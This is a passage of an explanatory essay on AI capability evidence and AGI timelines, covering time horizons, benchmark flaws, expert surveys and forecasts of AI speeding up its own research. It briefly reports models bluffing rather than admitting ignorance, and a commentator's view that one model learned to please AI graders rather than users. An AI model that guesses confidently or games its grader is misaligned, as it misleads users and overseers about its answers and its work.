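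In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it was 4%. People bluff too, but there is no human score for comparison. The figures show that a highly capable model can still fail to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but also that frequent guessing is avoidable, since one leading model rarely does it.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

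The evidence from OpenAI's own researchers lies between these extremes. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rate varied widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for three broad categories, which the table combines with OpenAI's figures for three narrower jobs:

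| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The only human comparison is the time a person would need. OpenAI does not say that people would complete every task, so a 46% success rate does not mean that agents are 46% as good as its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If they learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

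OpenAI also looked at where the ideas came from. The pretraining researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's agent Codex. One of them said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. According to Infobae, one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

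### Time horizons

METR summarises an agent's ability as a length of time. Its **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent has a given chance of success. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β (beta) describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

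Horizon = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

METR (2026) also uses this to calculate 80% horizons. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is two hours, and its 98% horizon is only about ten minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent can replace someone for a working day. It also doesn't mean the agent runs for eight hours, since it may need only minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

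In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks. Combining the new results with older estimates for early models, it found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or grown 3.6-fold a year. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March, and much stronger models have come out since, so the February estimate is out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that METR skips some models and may take a while to measure others.

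OpenAI's completion rates allow a similar rough calculation. If the typical task lies near the middle of each range, the March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October figures a little over two hours. But GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of physics problems that typically take an expert up to a day, so its 50% horizon for those problems must be far longer. The same agent can have very different time horizons for different kinds of task.

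### Why the ability profile is uneven

One likely cause is that some answers are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers. A program can easily check millions of calculations or formal proofs, but no program can reliably determine whether a research proposal is promising. Hong and colleagues also found that systems did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

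When the grader is an AI model, training may teach a model to please the grader instead of the user. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the model's results at Epoch AI.

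Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. Testing code is easier than judging a piece of communication, yet OpenAI's agents did far better at communication than at writing code for the systems that run its models. Perhaps researchers accept a rough message more readily than rough software. The code also has to fit into a large private system and meet requirements that nobody thought to put in the request.

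Missing context of this kind affects even the strongest models. The Decoder describes a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks. Fable 5, the best model tested, fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models overlooked whole files or returned unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources. Employees pick up many such details on the job.

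Training data also affects the comparison. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, including some that depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Published papers contain finished calculations but rarely record why a physicist dropped one question and took up another.

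It can be hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of instructions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but identified none of them on its own. Mollick could not decide whether it lacked taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted.

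### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of California San Diego and one at the University of Virginia argued in *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from the way people judge each other. Nobody has to be perfect, know everything or outdo all other humans to count as intelligent. If machines are held to the same standard, the researchers conclude, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

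Their evidence comes in three levels, which Johnson summarises for the University of California:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

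Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third. As evidence for the first level, they cite an experiment from March 2025 in which participants held short text conversations with a person and a model and had to say which was which. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. In the months after the article appeared, the proofs in mathematics provided good evidence that AI had reached the third level in that field. Chandra and colleagues could not name a comparable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics.

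*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the article treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. A system could be generally intelligent and still fall short of the stricter definitions of AGI.

Another objection is that we should not treat people and language models as black boxes and compare only their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from human minds, while engineers built language models to predict tokens. This may be a good reason not to call the two kinds of intelligence the same, but it has little bearing on premise 3, which is about results.

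The objection does expose a weakness in inferring general ability from a few impressive results. Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and notice that an experiment has failed. A machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another. *A Definition of AGI* reported such a gap between GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory. An olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, so the machine's other abilities have to be tested separately.

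More people made the claim as models improved. Latent Space reported that when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived. In November, Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He left out physical work and dealing with other people, and noted that using a computer is only part of most jobs.

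By the looser standard of matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks, it is reasonable to argue that AGI has arrived, at least for self-contained tasks that someone gives the model. Chen and colleagues never claimed that AI surpasses people at everything, and Epoch AI's results show that by November 2026 it did not, even for work done entirely on a computer.

### How comparisons mislead

A model may have seen the test answers in training. The company Mercor, which sells tests and training data to AI developers, wrote a private extension to GDPval, a public benchmark of professional work. Mercor reports these scores:

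| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The private tasks may be harder, but Fable 5 went from last place among these five to first, so the public scores were a poor guide to which model would do best on new work. Tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge the other four.

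Counting only the best of several attempts makes a system look more reliable than it is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that on a test of financial and data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would produce about that result. If one success in five were enough, the same model would score over 99.99%. The stricter count is more useful to an employer who will see only one answer and can't easily check it, but the looser count is fair for mathematical proofs, because a program can pick out a correct proof from the attempts.

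A model can score well on average and still make a single mistake that renders a piece of work unusable. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Only about 14% of its reports would need no correction. The time saved depends on how quickly a person can find and fix the faults, and finding them may mean redoing much of the work.

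Another problem is that comparing one person with a system trained on most of the published literature mainly shows who has the wider range. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so a single physicist would lose badly to GPT-6 Astra on the whole set. That result would be weak evidence about who is better in a given specialty, and even weaker evidence about who learns more from the same experience. A fair test of skill in a specialty would compare the system with a specialist who has access to the relevant papers.

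A gap found last year may also have closed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Epoch AI had found that models did not get better with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card-based board game. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Epoch AI found that it played better on average than the median human and occasionally as well as the best people. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose sixfold from the first results to Fable 5's. Other gaps have been slower to close. In November, Wang tested newer models on TASTE and found them no better at choosing between research proposals than Fable 5 had been in August.

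## Turning the arguments into a forecast

Forecasters turn arguments like these into dates by extending past trends, surveying experts or modelling how far AI speeds up its own development. Whichever method they use, the date depends on whether machines can learn new work from as little experience as people do, and on whether the forecast covers physical work. Many forecasters don't state what they assume about one or both of these.

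### Extending past trends

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If such trends continue, the researchers expect leading models to have success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

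A rough calculation extrapolates the odds of success. The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, so the odds rose from 1.5:1 to 2.33:1, or about 1.56-fold. At that rate, they would reach about 11.5:1 at the start of 2030, which is a success rate of 92%.

The forecast leaves out physical work and defines success as only "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than outperforming the best people. It also assumes that whatever has driven progress so far, including huge amounts of training data, will keep working on the remaining tasks.

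To get a date from a trend, someone must first decide what level counts as success. METR's February 2026 estimate put the leading model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, and horizons had been growing 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month of working time in early 2028, and a working year at the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this trend to predict when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does.

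They now prefer to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes engineers' work, by estimating how long the part of this multiplier above 1 takes to double. If the multiplier were 1.5 today and the part above 1 doubled every six months, the multiplier would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the annual output of today's world economy. Revenue partly reflects weaknesses in learning and physical work, because customers won't keep paying for work that AI can't do. But revenue trends change often, and it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

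An older method uses the brain to estimate how much compute a human-level AI would need, then predicts when developers will have that much. A single leading chip already matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so the date now depends mostly on the compute needed for training, and therefore on learning efficiency. If a machine needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person, and training compute rises in proportion, making up the difference would take five years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Even a huge disagreement about learning efficiency may therefore shift the date by only a few years, provided that growth continues and there is enough experience to learn from.

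### Surveying experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest-running series of surveys since then comes from AI Impacts. It asks about two events, which AI Impacts defines as follows:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** AI can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.
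- **Full automation of labour:** for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions include physical work. They also concern what is feasible, so neither requires that employers actually replace anyone.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, led by Katja Grace. Respondents put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, according to VentureBeat.

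The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the dates at which respondents in each round saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task:

| Survey | 50% date for all tasks |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
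| 2024 | 2042 |

In the 2024 survey, the date for all occupations was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for all tasks. These answers are inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording and definitions may contribute. Perhaps people think of a list of tests when asked about "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation". The gap is a good reason not to treat 2042 as settled expert opinion about either event.

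A single date also doesn't show how unsure the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two dates instead, each with a probability, and suggests a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded. Staff at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the AI proofs of 2026.

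In a newer but much smaller poll, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% considered it impossible. About 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Surveys rarely include a question about whether respondents expect that breakthrough to concern learning, so it is hard to tell why they chose their dates.

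Answers also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

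If AI helps researchers build better AI, extrapolating from past progress will underestimate future progress, so the AI Futures Project models this feedback. Much of its latest forecast relies on a METR report of November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

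METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Suppose a milestone is four years of research away at the old pace. At a constant 1.7 times that pace, it would take about 2.4 years. If the pace started at 1.7 times the old one and doubled after each year's worth of progress, the four years' worth would take about 7, 3.5, 1.8 and 0.9 months, or 13 months in total. But if each improvement were harder to find than the last, as critics of the intelligence explosion expect, the pace might level off or fall.

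Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. The methods gave these dates:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
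| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full feedback model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

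Research taste is another weak point. In a typical run of the full model that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But in November, newer AI models scored no better than chance on the TASTE benchmark. Although the benchmark measures only one part of research taste, these scores are a reason to give the February date less weight.

Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, while real research is messier. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do inside the company at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. The AI Futures Project has started using data from inside companies too, so the dispute is increasingly about which data to trust.

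None of these methods covers physical work. They can also leave out learning efficiency if AI becomes good enough at research to solve that problem. That may happen, but AI would have to do research at the highest level before it could learn as efficiently as a person.

AI Futures Project has changed its dates a great deal. Its AI 2027 scenario, from April 2025, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. In December 2025, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, the group moved that date to 2034. By April 2026 its forecasts were getting shorter again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Updating a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but swings this large within a year show how sensitive these dates are to each new piece.

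### What current forecasts predict

Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. He uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Lifland and colleagues also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

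Others give lower probabilities. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a study that included 69 economists, who on average gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive.

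| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does typical people's cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
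| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Economists | "Rapid" AI progress | 14% by 2030 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Someone could agree with Legg about the cognitive tasks typical people can do and still expect that machines won't do every task, including plumbing and childcare, better than people until 2042. Only the last two events in the table clearly include physical work, so they come closest to the everyday claim that AI will surpass people at everything. The forecasts for those two events are also the oldest in the table.

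The direction of recent changes in the forecasts is clearer than the dates. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both Dettmers and the team of Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI will never happen, but their arguments do not show that AI is limited to the human level.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

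Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

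| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

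Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054, but OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to its earlier pace. He also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in a given time will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than from 10% to 12%.

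Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on total economic output and employment so far. But forecasts about work have often overestimated AI, whereas forecasts about tests have tended to underestimate it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

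Much older predictions were also too early. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

Simon had no long record of measured progress to extend, so his failed prediction does not discredit today's trend forecasts. It does show how easily an expert can mistake success at a few intellectual tasks for progress towards all of them. AI has passed tests with checkable answers sooner than recent forecasters expected, but it has been slower than they expected to take over whole jobs. Their record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to keep improving faster than forecast in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AI surpassing people at everything they do.

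### A worked example with three conditions

A reader can make a forecast by giving probabilities to the conditions the claim requires. Take the chance that each of the following will be true by the end of 2035. The numbers are only examples:

- Machines match people at cognitive work: 80%.
- Machines learn new work as flexibly as people do: 60%.
- Machines match people at physical work: 50%.

If the conditions were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. They probably aren't independent, because AI that excels at research could help solve the problems of learning and robotics, and a long slowdown in AI development would hold back all three.

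Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the fast one, the three probabilities are 95%, 90% and 80%. In the slow one, they are 65%, 30% and 20%. The averages are still 80%, 60% and 50%, but the chance of all three is now:

- Fast future: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4%
- Slow future: 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3.9%
- Average: about 36%

The probability that all three conditions hold can't exceed 50%, the probability of the least likely one. It would reach 50% only if the other two were certain to hold whenever machines matched people at physical work.

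| Relation between the conditions | Cognitive work and learning | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 24% |
| Two futures, as above | 53% | 36% |
| As closely linked as possible | 60% | 50% |

The same opinions about each condition can therefore produce a total of 24% or 50%. Leaving out physical work raises the total in every row. The total could also fall below 24% if meeting one condition made another less likely, for example if the profits from office work drew investment away from robots.

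To allow for correlation without inventing two futures, a reader can ask about each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

With the two futures above, this is 0.80 × 0.66 × 0.69, or about 36% again. Skipping this step is a common way to make AI progress look unlikely. Simply multiplying the chances of ten conditions at 90% each gives only 35%, even when most of them would come true together.

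Machines could meet these conditions by matching people without surpassing them. If machines that met all three had an 80% chance of also surpassing the best people by 2035, the 36% would fall to 29%.

### Which observations should change the numbers

An observation should change a probability only if it is more likely when the condition will be met than when it won't. In terms of odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the condition will be met ÷ chance of it if not)

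For flexible learning, the most useful observation would be a model that spends several months in an unfamiliar job and improves about as fast as a new employee, without its developers collecting special training data. If this observation is three times as likely when the condition will be met by 2035 as when it won't, it would raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, and the probability from 60% to 82%. Another perfect score on short games with fixed rules should change the probability much less, since systems have already achieved that. The probability should fall if models keep getting better at tests for several years but still need retraining for each company's procedures.

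The 80% forecast for cognitive work should rise if models start to meet an employer's full standard on tasks that nobody chose with AI in mind, such as Epoch AI's own work or ordinary freelance projects. It should rise further if they also become good at deciding which research is worth doing. Another famous proof would raise it only slightly, because mathematics is already AI's strongest field. The forecast should fall if several new generations of models still make basic mistakes in office work.

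For physical work, the most useful evidence is how reliably robots perform in places they have never seen. It would be strong evidence if a robot could clean strangers' kitchens for months with as few accidents as a human cleaner, or if driverless cars could handle construction zones without special fixes. A polished video of one successful attempt would not be strong evidence. If robots were still failing at most long household chores in 2030, a forecast of 50% by 2035 would be too high.

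Correlation means that evidence about one condition also affects the others. In the example with two futures, learning for certain that machines will learn flexibly by 2035 would make the fast future more likely and raise the probability for physical work from 50% to 65%. How closely to link the conditions depends largely on whether AI keeps speeding up its own development. The case for a strong link would be much better if METR repeated its study in 2027 and found a speed-up well above 1.7, and robotics was also improving faster. If the speed-up had stayed near 1.7 and no company was ready to rely on AI researchers alone by the end of that year, the dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* would have been too early, and a forecast should treat the three conditions as more independent.
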